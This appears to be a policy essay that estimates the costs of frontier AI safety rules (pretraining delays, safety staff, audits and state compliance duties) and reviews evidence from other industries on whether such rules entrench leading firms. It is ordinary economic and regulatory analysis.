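On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, moving it from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that such a delay is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

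The delay may have cost Anthropic much less than that. The company continued its other research, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a forecasting model that estimated the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. If so, the delay would have cost almost nothing, but outsiders cannot check this.

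Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence about the cost, because they may have been reacting to other things, including weekend rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Suppose a challenger has to postpone its next model by six weeks. If it spends $1.2 billion a year on staff and rented chips, it spends about $140 million during the delay. Some of that spending is still useful, because engineers can improve existing models and the chips can serve customers. But a leader has more models to improve and more customers waiting for computing power. A challenger that rented its chips for one big training run may have little else to do with them.

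Estimates for data centres give a rough idea of what idle equipment costs. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the loss is proportional, a six-week delay would cost about $58 million. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it would take in $58 million in less than eight hours. But Anthropic has much more equipment that could stand idle, so its own loss could be far larger.

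How much a delay hurts sales depends on what the challenger sells. A company that attracts customers mainly by having the newest model loses sales whenever that model is late. Mistral would probably lose fewer. CFi.CN's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026) reports that Mistral's main income comes from installing models and AI agents for large organisations and helping them train models on their own data. Those customers would still need Mistral's engineers during a delay.

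How long a rule would delay a challenger also depends on whether the regulator requires the pause itself or the security standard the pause was meant to achieve. If every developer had to wait six weeks, a challenger whose security was already good enough would be delayed unnecessarily. If every developer had to reach Anthropic's new standard before training, that challenger could start at once, while one with weak security might need six months. Requiring the standard would make more sense for safety, but it could be much harder on a challenger with weak security.

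Leaders have also accepted longer delays. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months. The challenger in the example would spend $400 million in that time. If it had no other new product to sell, it would have to get most of that money from investors or savings.

Under its other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". A rule that copied this practice exactly would not affect a challenger whose models were behind the leaders'.

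Even if the rule covered everyone, it would probably set the leader back more. The leader would lose the use of its best research tool during the wait, while a challenger could often spend those two weeks using another developer's better model, if that developer's terms allowed it. Lifland's model suggests that keeping up the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to consider would delay it by about two months. This safeguard is therefore a counterexample to the second premise, because it mainly burdens the leader.

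### What leaders and challengers can afford

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026), equivalent to $68 billion a year. Among challengers, Mistral is the most useful comparison because some of its figures are public. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, had passed $400 million by February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. The company expected to exceed $1 billion during the year.

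The table below applies the earlier estimates to both companies. It assumes that each spends half its revenue on computing to serve customers, and that Mistral would need as many extra safety and security staff as Anthropic has moved into those roles.

| Yearly cost | Anthropic (about $68 billion) | Mistral (about $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the 2025 filter | 12% of revenue | 12% of revenue |
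| Running the 2026 filter | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Building the filter, at $15 million | 0.02% | 1.5% |
| 250 safety and security staff, at $125 million | 0.2% | 12.5% |

Staffing accounts for by far the biggest difference between the two companies. A cost of 12.5% of revenue could wipe out an ordinary business's profit, but both companies depend on investors' willingness to fund growth. Even Anthropic had returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue alone is therefore a poor measure of what either company can afford.

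Anthropic's revenue is about 68 times Mistral's, but it has raised only about 19 times as much money from investors. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced that the company had raised another €3 billion, or about $3.5 billion. The safety and security staff would cost less than 4% of that round each year. With roughly $4 billion from earlier rounds, Mistral has raised about $7.5 billion in total. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

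Computing power separates the two companies far more than safeguards do. Anthropic has promised to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. Mistral's plan for data centres in Europe totals about $4.6 billion. If the requirement cost Mistral $125 million a year, a year's savings from removing it would pay for less than 3% of that plan and barely narrow the gap with Anthropic.

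The table leaves out a more serious problem for Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models. However much it spent on security staff, those models could not comply with a strict rule on weight security or filters.

Other companies behind the leaders vary widely in what they can afford. Meta can pay for safeguards out of its advertising business, so its AI revenue is a poor measure of what it can spend. Cohere doesn't appear to publish accounts detailed enough for a similar comparison. A startup with revenue of $50 million could not pay for 250 specialists, who would cost two and a half times that amount.

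Whether the second premise holds for a company like Mistral depends mostly on how many of those specialists it would need. With 50 people instead of 250, the cost would fall to $25 million, or 2.5% of revenue. A smaller developer has less code to check, fewer buildings to guard and fewer employees to vet, so it could probably manage with a smaller team. But it faces the same hackers as Anthropic and must test its models for the same dangers, so the team cannot shrink in proportion to its revenue.

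## What testing, audit and reporting duties cost

Published estimates suggest that the testing, auditing and reporting required by an AI safety law cost far less than the safeguards, such as building a filter or guarding the model's weights. One detailed estimate from 2023 put compliance costs at between 0.07% and 1.34% of what a developer invests in a model, which is too little to support the objection's second premise. But that estimate assumed that developers already had safety teams, and it left out the cost of delay. There is less evidence on the newer state laws, because official analyses have mostly counted what the government would spend.

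### The Future Society's estimate

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimated the cost of complying with the most demanding draft under consideration while EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. That draft, Article 28b of the European Parliament's version, would have required developers of general-purpose models to test them with independent experts, document them and run a quality management system. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering, so it had a reason to find the costs low, but it chose several assumptions that raised its estimate.

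The smallest model it considered takes 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, a one followed by 24 zeros. The compliance bill for that model has three items:

- **Internal testing, €362,500.** Three legal and operations staff and two specialist testers work on the model for three months at San Francisco salaries.
- **External testing, €101,162.** Outside experts work for ten days at $3,000 a day, their firm adds a flat €30,000, and the developer assigns the equivalent of one and a half employees to help them for a month. That makes about €92,000. The estimate then adds 10%, on the assumption that one model in ten fails and needs a second evaluation.
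- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** Most of this comes from a figure that the European Commission had produced for other kinds of AI system.

The total is €823,662. The model itself costs €60.7 million, of which €41.4 million pays for a year of staff and nearly all the rest buys chips and other hardware. Compliance as a share of everything the developer spends is therefore:

823,662 / (60,683,754 + 823,662) = 1.34%

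The same method gives these results for larger models:

| Operations in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between the top and bottom rows, the investment grows about 33 times while the compliance cost less than doubles. Testing takes longer for a larger model, but the paperwork costs the same. The moat objection is therefore right that compliance is mostly a fixed cost. The cost is also small, and a company that has raised €60 million for a model is unlikely to abandon it over another €0.8 million.

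### What the estimate leaves out

Some of the assumptions make compliance look like a smaller share of investment. The Future Society took half of OpenAI's staff costs for 2022 and used that figure for models of every size, so staff make up two-thirds of the investment in the smallest one. A challenger would probably have a smaller team, and if it spent €10 million on staff, compliance would be 2.7% of the total. The estimate also assigns the full price of the chips to a single model. If a developer trained four models like GPT-4 on the same chips and had to test each one, compliance's share would rise from 0.22% to about 0.7%.

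The estimate is still small after these corrections. A more serious problem for the moat question is that The Future Society counted only the work that Article 28b would have added. It assumed that every affected company already had its own attack testers, which was reasonable for a group that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A newcomer without such a team would have to build one as well as pay for the extra testing, so an estimate of added cost based on established companies will understate its disadvantage.

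The estimate also excludes the expensive items, such as a misuse filter, stronger weight security and overnight monitoring, although Article 28b asked for appropriate levels of safety and cybersecurity. By a rough estimate, the safety and security staff that Anthropic has moved cost $125 million a year, about 80 times the compliance bill for the largest model in the table.

The Future Society's estimate also leaves out the cost of delay. It expected 90% of the largest models to fail their first external evaluation and assumed each evaluation would take up to three months. It budgeted for a second evaluation, but not for fixing the model or for waiting. The challenger in the earlier example has costs of $1.2 billion a year, so it would spend $300 million during an extra three months. If even a tenth of that were wasted, the loss would be many times the cost of the evaluation. The timetable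 a law sets for testing could therefore matter much more to a challenger than the evaluators' fees.

### Hours predicted by language models

Critics of regulation suspect that official cost estimates are too low. To check, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours complying with certain rules would take (*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, 2025).

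One of the rules comes from California's privacy law. It requires businesses that sell personal data, or use software to make important decisions about people, to assess the risk to consumers' privacy. Economists working for the state talked to people in industry and estimated that this would take 120 hours in the first year. Claude and Grok predicted 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT predicted 90 to 250. All three predicted more work in later years than the state did. Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate such costs, though ChatGPT's first-year range includes the official figure.

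Even if the highest prediction is right, it has little bearing on frontier AI. The rule could cover up to 52,326 businesses, few of which train large models, and it addresses privacy rather than catastrophic risk. At the state's average wage of $56.40 an hour, 580 hours of work would cost about $33,000, or about $86,000 at the $148 an hour that Rinehart gives for outside consultants. Either amount would be noticeable to a small retailer but not to a frontier developer.

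The method is also weak, because a language model prompted to act as a compliance officer has no timesheets to draw on. It generates a plausible number from its training text, which may include both official estimates and trade associations' complaints about them, so agreement between two models is not independent confirmation. Rinehart calls the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check. A proper test would compare the models' estimates for an older rule with the hours companies actually recorded.

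He also tried the method on a rule much closer to frontier AI. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. It expected no more than 15 companies to be covered, so the average would be 333 hours each with 15 companies, or 1,000 with five. The estimates for a company's first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude, so the highest was about four times the lowest.

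Business groups told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who had no obvious expertise in frontier AI, suggested that each developer might spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Even $815,500, the highest figure in this dispute, is 0.16% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, which is too little to create a moat.

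### What officials estimated for the state laws

The official cost figures California's legislators had for SB 53 covered the state's expenses. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August 2025 that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight new posts. The committee gave no figure for developers, even though the bill at that stage would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030.

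Legislators removed the audit requirement a few weeks later and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed these changes without estimating what the remaining duties would cost a company. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) then reprinted the Department of Justice's August figures, although incident reports would go to a different agency under the amended bill.

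Fiscal reports of this kind are meant to tell legislators about the public budget. StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes a similar one for another AI bill. Because the report omitted the cost to business, legislators had to rely on interested parties for that information. The bill's sponsors called its demands on large companies "minimal" compared with what those companies already did voluntarily. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations complained of "significant costs" but gave no number in the letter that the privacy committee quoted. They also objected that the bill concentrated on large developers when small ones could build dangerous models too, which is nearly the reverse of the moat objection.

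Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If so, the law added almost nothing to Anthropic's costs but imposed new ones on any challenger that did not already follow those practices. But the practices mostly involve writing and publishing documents, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford.

New York goes further by requiring large developers to pay "pro rata shares" of what the state spends on administering the law, under the RAISE Act amendments published by the New York State Senate. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. They don't set an amount or specify what the shares are in proportion to. New York doesn't appear to have published the fee or any estimate of developers' compliance costs.

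If New York's office cost $2 million a year, in line with California's figures, and ten developers split the bill equally, each would pay $200,000. That is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.0003% for one with $68 billion. The state could easily remove even this small advantage for leaders by dividing the bill in proportion to revenue.

Records of what developers actually spend in New York will take time to accumulate. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's AI oversight office had just hired its first full-time employee. Registration was due to begin in November and enforcement in January 2027.

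### The price of outside evaluation

Audits probably cost more than filling in reports, because they require scarce experts. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety bill on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law requires a yearly independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

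As a rough estimate, four auditors working for 60 days at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day would charge $720,000. If the developer spent the same amount on staff time to answer their questions, the audit would cost about $1.4 million. A more demanding requirement would copy Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators. At the same rate, five evaluators working in the company for 220 days a year would cost $3.3 million annually.

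| Yearly cost | $500 million in revenue | $1 billion (about Mistral's size) | $68 billion (about Anthropic's size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit, at $1.4 million | 0.3% | 0.14% | 0.002% |
| Five resident evaluators, at $3.3 million | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.005% |

The relative gap between the companies in the table is very large, but none of them would leave the market over a cost of 0.7% of revenue. For a startup with $10 million in revenue, however, the audit alone would cost 14% of revenue.

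The daily rate is the least certain part of this calculation. It is an assumption from 2023, when academics and nonprofits such as METR did most outside evaluations at prices that did not reflect a commercial market. The Future Society expected evaluation to become a routine service, like the safety certification of cars or medical devices. That would make it cheaper, but evaluators could raise their prices if several governments require audits before enough people can carry them out.

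Evaluators could also be fully booked when a challenger needs them. If five firms are qualified to test frontier models and the leading developers book all of them for the spring, a challenger with a finished model would have to wait until summer. It would lose far more from the delay than from the evaluators' fees, and subsidizing those fees would not shorten the wait. A government worried about a moat would need to train more evaluators, or let developers release their models on time when no evaluator is available.

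### How wrong the forecasts could be

Official estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes have been unreliable, with large errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The review found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's judgement and had few ways to check the result afterwards. The two errors are extreme cases, so they don't show whether a typical estimate is too high or too low.

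Estimators also have predictable biases. An agency or campaign group that wants a rule has reason to assume that companies will comply smoothly, while a trade association that opposes it has reason to assume that compliance will be difficult and to count work its members would do anyway. A company planning its own budget has no such motive, but can still be badly wrong if it has never been through the process.

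*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) describes a pilot project that a European city invited PerceptIn, a startup that makes small driverless vehicles, to run. PerceptIn budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for the approval process. Officials asked for a plan covering 40 risky situations, and each answer from the engineers led to more questions. The process took 400 working days and cost $200,000, both twenty times the budget. Across its projects, PerceptIn spent an average of $344,000 on compliance, 2.3 times its research and development costs. A study for the European Commission had estimated that compliance would add about 17% to the cost of developing an AI product.

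Wu and Liu run PerceptIn and recommend a new kind of business that would handle compliance for startups, so they gain if readers find the problem alarming. Their total also includes expenses that might not count as compliance costs, such as a marketing campaign in Japan to win officials' confidence. And vehicles on public roads need local permission, unlike chatbots. But the reason for the overrun could apply to AI models. Costs are harder to predict when officials can keep asking questions until they are satisfied than when a rule requires a fixed list of documents. A leading company that has been through the process before can guess what officials will ask.

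Engineering costs, by contrast, can fall. When Anthropic redesigned its misuse filter, the extra computing it required dropped from 23.7% to about 1%. One filter and one startup cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that forecasters risk overestimating technical costs that engineers are working to reduce and underestimating the cost of procedures that officials can extend.

If The Future Society underestimated compliance costs twentyfold, as PerceptIn did, compliance for the smallest model in its table would cost €16.5 million, or 21% of the total, which could keep a challenger out. For the largest model it would cost €28 million, or 1.4%. California and New York apply their laws only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the largest size in the table, so at the table's 2023 chip prices their duties would look affordable even after an error this big. If better chips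 have since cut the investment in such a model from €2 billion to €400 million, the €28 million would be nearly 7% of the total, enough to worry a challenger whose main advantage is cheap training.

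## What happened to market entry after regulation in other industries

Studies of other industries partly support the objection's third premise, that some challengers leave the market, stay out or stay small, and the market then concentrates. In several industries, fewer firms or products entered after a costly rule. The evidence that existing competitors left is weaker, and in one well-measured case most of the rise in concentration disappeared within months. None of these studies measured the effect of requiring every firm to match the leader's safeguards, so they can only suggest what such a rule would do in AI.

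### Cement plants after 1990

American cement resembles frontier AI in that entry is expensive and each market has few firms. Cement is heavy and cheap, so producers sell most of it locally, and the median regional market has four producers. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (2012), the economist Stephen Ryan studied the industry before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required every large polluter to obtain an operating permit. A company building a new plant also had to pay engineers to report on its likely effects on local air and water. Industry sources expected this extra certification to add $5 million to $10 million to the cost of a plant.

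Ryan's data cover 27 regional markets from 1980 to 1999. New firms entered 15 times before the amendments and 4 times afterwards. That drop does not by itself show that entry became more expensive, because firms also stay away when they expect low profits. Nobody publishes what it costs to enter the cement business, so Ryan worked it out backwards from what firms did:

1. He estimated demand and production costs, which together give the yearly profit of a plant of a given size in a given market.
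2. He estimated how often firms entered, expanded or closed, depending on how much capacity their competitors had.
3. He used both sets of estimates to simulate many possible futures for a new plant. The average discounted profit, minus the cost of construction, is the value of entering.
4. He looked for the entry costs that would make the actual frequency of entry sensible for a firm that wants to maximise profit, separately for the years before and after 1990.

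The last step assumes that each potential entrant faces its own entry cost, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and enters only if the cost is below the value of entering, V. Leaving out a small fixed cost of construction, the chance of entry in a given year is:

chance of entry = Φ((V − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. For the period before 1990, Ryan estimated the mean, μ, at about $183 million and the spread, σ, at about $102 million. If entering was worth $50 million, the chance of entry was 9.6%. After 1990 the mean rose to $223 million, the spread hardly changed, and the chance fell to 3.8%.

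The average cost of entry rose by 22%. The cost of making a ton of cement did not change measurably, so almost all of the burden fell on newcomers. Ryan simulated 200 years of a typical market with two established firms and room for two more. The market had four firms in about 132 of those years under the old entry costs and in 78 under the new ones. The price of cement rose by about 2%, and the larger established firm gained about $33 million in profit over the whole period, in present value. Its own permit probably cost it less than a third of that. The moat objection predicts this result, although the estimated gain is imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. Ryan put the national loss to buyers and producers at $810 million or more, without counting any benefit from cleaner air.

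The main doubt is whether the regulation caused the change. The estimated cost of entry rose by about $41 million, at least four times what the industry said certification would cost. Companies may also have been worried about delay, lawsuits or a refusal, which an engineering estimate would not include. But Ryan compared two periods and had no comparison group of similar plants exempt from the rule. His figures show that real cement prices were lower from 1991 to 1994 than in any year of the 1980s. Low prices could also have deterred investors, and his method would count much of that reluctance as a higher cost of entry.

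Exits also fell, from 51 before the amendments to 6 afterwards. The cement evidence therefore supports the claim that a rule can keep new firms out, but not the claim that it drives existing firms away.

The same amendments introduced minimum air-pollution standards based on the best-controlled plants, which are the closest thing in American law to a leading-practice requirement. Ryan measured the effect of a procedure that applied mainly to newcomers, not the effect of these standards. He reports that the EPA took 12 years to issue final requirements for the newly regulated pollutants, so established plants did not have to meet any new emission limit during the period he studied. A leading-practice requirement for AI would also bind established developers, so it might give them less of an advantage.

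### Small factories

The cement study covers a single industry with only large plants. *Environmental Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments* (Dean, Brown and Stango, 2000) compared 170 manufacturing industries over ten years. Industries with more intense environmental regulation had fewer new small establishments, but regulation did not affect the formation of large ones. Dean, Brown and Stango concluded that regulation gives small entrants higher costs per unit of output, which is the fixed-cost argument behind the objection's second premise.

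In *Pollution Regulation as a Barrier to the Formation of Small Manufacturing Establishments*, an earlier report for the US Small Business Administration, Dean (1994) counted more than 11,000 pages of federal environmental rules and estimated that complying with them cost over $100 billion a year.

It is hard to tell whether regulation caused this pattern. Industries that pollute heavily, such as oil refining, often favour large plants for technical reasons and also face more rules, so a researcher has to separate these two influences before attributing the lack of small plants to regulation. An establishment is also a single site, not a company. If a large manufacturer opens one big factory instead of two small ones, there are fewer small establishments but no fewer competitors.

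The finding about large entrants is more useful for AI. If the pattern carried over, a requirement might discourage a startup with $50 million in revenue but have no visible effect on a company like Meta entering with billions. The market could still gain competitors, but they would come from other parts of the technology industry.

### Website suppliers after the GDPR

Economists studying the effects of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have an unusually clear starting date, because enforcement began on 25 May 2018. The law restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. It affects websites partly through their vendors, which are outside companies that supply services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video hosting. Many vendors collect data about a site's visitors, so each one adds to the site's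 legal risk.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites contacted during 2018, using repeated visits that appeared to come from a user in France. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from about 14.5 to 12.5.

"Privacy and Market Concentration" measured the GDPR's effect on web technology vendors with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four equal firms score 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. With all vendors treated as one market, the index rose 17% after the GDPR took effect, from 146 to 171. For advertising vendors it rose 25%. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival before the GDPR and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google. Concentration fell by about 6% among vendors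 that neither Google nor Facebook owned, so the overall rise came from those two companies.

*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Websites serving people outside the EU cut back on vendors too, although the law did not bind them.

By the end of 2018, however, the overall index was back at 146. Among the larger categories, only advertising, which regulators watched most closely, was clearly still affected, with concentration 6.3% above its earlier level. A supporter of regulation could say the moat was temporary. A critic could answer that websites stopped worrying about the law because European regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right. They had no comparison group of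 unaffected websites, and the number of vendors per site had been growing for years, so they trust their one-week result more than the later figures. They also did not observe prices, so they cannot show whether customers paid more.

Compliance costs alone may not explain the shift, because websites were choosing which suppliers to keep. A site may have kept Google because its product was better or because it seemed more likely to comply with the law. A similar problem could arise in AI even if every challenger could afford the safeguards. A bank that is unsure whether a challenger's filter meets a legal benchmark may buy from the company whose filter is the benchmark, and a leading-practice requirement would make that choice especially tempting.

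### Apps that vanished or never appeared

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They collected quarterly data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third during 2018, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. They attribute both declines to the GDPR, which raised developers' costs and made it harder to earn money from targeted advertising.

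The decline in new apps could matter more to users than the loss of old ones. A developer can see that an existing app has few users and withdraw it with little harm to anyone, but cannot know which new app will succeed. If success were completely unpredictable, halving the number of new apps would halve the number of future hits. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. They estimate that in the long run the law would reduce the value users get from apps by about a third, leaving aside any benefit from better privacy.

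Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that much of the disappearance had a cause other than the GDPR. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to work with recent versions of Android, and it then removed those that developers had not updated. It was also removing copies of popular apps and apps without a privacy policy. In late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, Google's store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day. Apple's store had no comparable drop. Its total stayed level between the first two quarters of 2018 and then fell from 2.03 million to 1.96 million, continuing a decline that had begun in 2016.

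This criticism badly weakens the claim that the law removed a third of all apps. But Apple's store is an imperfect comparison. Apple charges developers $99 a year, so many neglected apps had presumably left already, leaving fewer for the GDPR to remove.

The decline in new apps is harder to attribute to Google's purge, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also fell by about half on Apple's store. But entry had started falling on both stores before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, which the EU had passed two years earlier, or the app market may have been slowing for other reasons.

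A survey of 650 German developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had finished an app but decided not to launch it. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it could understate the effect. It also relied on developers' own explanations, and some might rather blame a law than a lack of customers. Even so, it is good evidence that the GDPR stopped some products.

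The loss of apps after the GDPR does not show that the market became more concentrated, because the market shares of popular apps hardly change if a million apps with almost no users disappear. The GDPR also restricted a main source of revenue for free apps, whereas a misuse filter that refuses one harmless request in 2,000 barely reduces an AI company's income.

### Regulation and new businesses across the economy

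If regulation in general kept new firms out, the industries where it grew fastest should have lost the most startups. Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, looked for this pattern. The share of American establishments that were newly opened fell from 13.7% in 1980 to 11.7% just before the recession that began in late 2007, while federal regulation grew. They measured regulation by counting words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rulebook, using a database whose software estimates which industries each passage affects. Waste management, for example, scored more than ten times as high as courier services.

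They found no significant relationship between an industry's regulation and its loss of startups or its slower job turnover. This result held when they allowed for delayed effects, looked at particular types of rule, and included regulation of an industry's suppliers. The decline was widespread across both lightly and heavily regulated industries.

This is good evidence against blaming regulation for the national decline, but weaker evidence about the effect of any single rule. A word count gives "must file a form" and "must guard the weights against foreign spies" equal weight, although one might cost $500 and the other $100 million. An average across industries can also obscure a few rules that greatly reduce entry, especially if other rules help newcomers. Other economists, using similar data but a different measure of business formation, have found fewer startups where federal rules had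 accumulated, so the result may also depend on the measure.

Goldschlag and Tabarrok give an example of how a safety rule could help entrants. If health inspectors check every restaurant, diners may be more willing to try one they have never heard of. AI customers could react the same way, so a challenger that passed a respected safety test might find it easier to win business from a famous competitor. A leading-practice requirement would help challengers in this way only if they could afford to meet it.

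Economists have also measured how the burden of compliance varies with a firm's size. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used detailed data on jobs in American workplaces. They estimated how much of each job consists of complying with government rules, and calculated what share of a firm's wages pays for that work. From 2002 to 2014, the average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%.

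Medium-sized firms, with around 500 employees, spent the largest share of wages on compliance, according to the published version by Trebbi and Zhang. That share exceeded the smallest firms' by about 47% and the largest firms' by 18%. If the smallest firms spent 2% of their wages on compliance, medium-sized ones would spend about 2.9% and the largest about 2.5%. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three possible reasons for this pattern. Fixed costs weigh less on a firm as it grows from medium-sized to large, while lighter rules for small firms and uneven enforcement can also change how much firms of different sizes pay.

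This fits the objection better than a simple contrast between small and large firms. The companies most likely to threaten the AI leaders are medium-sized, too big for most exemptions and too small to spread fixed costs over tens of billions in revenue. But the difference between medium-sized and large firms in the example is less than half a percentage point of wages, and ordinary regulation doesn't drive most medium-sized firms out of business. Matching a leader's safety staff would cost far more, 12.5% of revenue for a company of Mistral's size by the earlier estimate.

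The measure leaves out payments to outside lawyers and consultants. A research brief from the Cato Institute cites industry surveys that put these at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, so including them would probably not change the results much. A more important omission is firms that never started because of a rule, since payroll data only show what existing companies spend on compliance.

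### Credit-rating agencies and car dealers

Aidan Gomez, the Cohere chief executive who called the leading labs' plans a cartel, supports the charge with two historical cases. In his essay for Cohere, he writes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) picked three credit-rating agencies in 1975, never published criteria for joining them, and still recognised only three 25 years later. These agencies then gave their top rating to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

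The outline is accurate but omits some of the history. An SEC rule required stockbrokers to hold capital as a cushion against losses, and let them hold less against safer bonds. The SEC therefore had to decide whose ratings counted, and its staff recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Over the next 25 years it recognised four more agencies, but mergers brought the total back to three by the end of 2000, so the official barrier doesn't fully explain why there were so few. The SEC also didn't create the conflict of interest that Gomez describes, since the agencies had begun charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, before the rule existed.

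Congress replaced the informal system in 2006 with a registration process that any qualified agency could use. More agencies registered, but more than a decade later the original three still accounted for over 90% of outstanding ratings. Either their position never depended much on the SEC, or three decades of official recognition had given them an advantage that outlasted the informal system. If the second explanation is right, a government that accidentally created a moat in AI could not count on removing it by repealing the rule.

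SEC recognition gave a rating agency a licence to compete, but it did not require ratings to reach any particular accuracy, and a newcomer could not earn it simply by matching Moody's record. SEC staff mainly considered whether the market already relied on an agency's ratings, and few investors would rely on an agency that the SEC did not recognise. Under a leading-practice requirement, a challenger at least knows what it must build. The requirement would start to resemble the rating system if officials kept the benchmark secret or could reject an equally good safeguard without giving reasons.

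Gomez's comparison fits AI evaluators better than AI developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire their own verifiers, much as bond issuers hire rating agencies. Verifiers could lose their licences, so they would have a reason to be careful that rating agencies lacked in 1975. But the bill could still produce a few powerful verifiers that depend on their customers for income. That would create a regulatory moat around the evaluation business, and developers would face high fees and long waits.

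His other case is the European exemption for car distribution, Regulation 123/85, which took effect in 1985. Gomez writes that manufacturers won this waiver from competition law by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced cars because cars were complex, safety-critical machines. The exemption let a manufacturer limit the number of its dealers, give each a protected territory and restrict sales of competing brands. Gomez is right that technical complexity was part of the argument, since the official justification was that cars need expert maintenance and repair.

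The exemption let car manufacturers restrict competition among dealers and repairers. It did not determine how safe a car had to be, because separate European rules covered equipment such as brakes and lights. Independent garages and would-be dealers bore most of the burden, while rival manufacturers could use the exemption too. In 2002 the European Commission replaced it with a stricter one that, among other things, gave independent garages better access to technical information.

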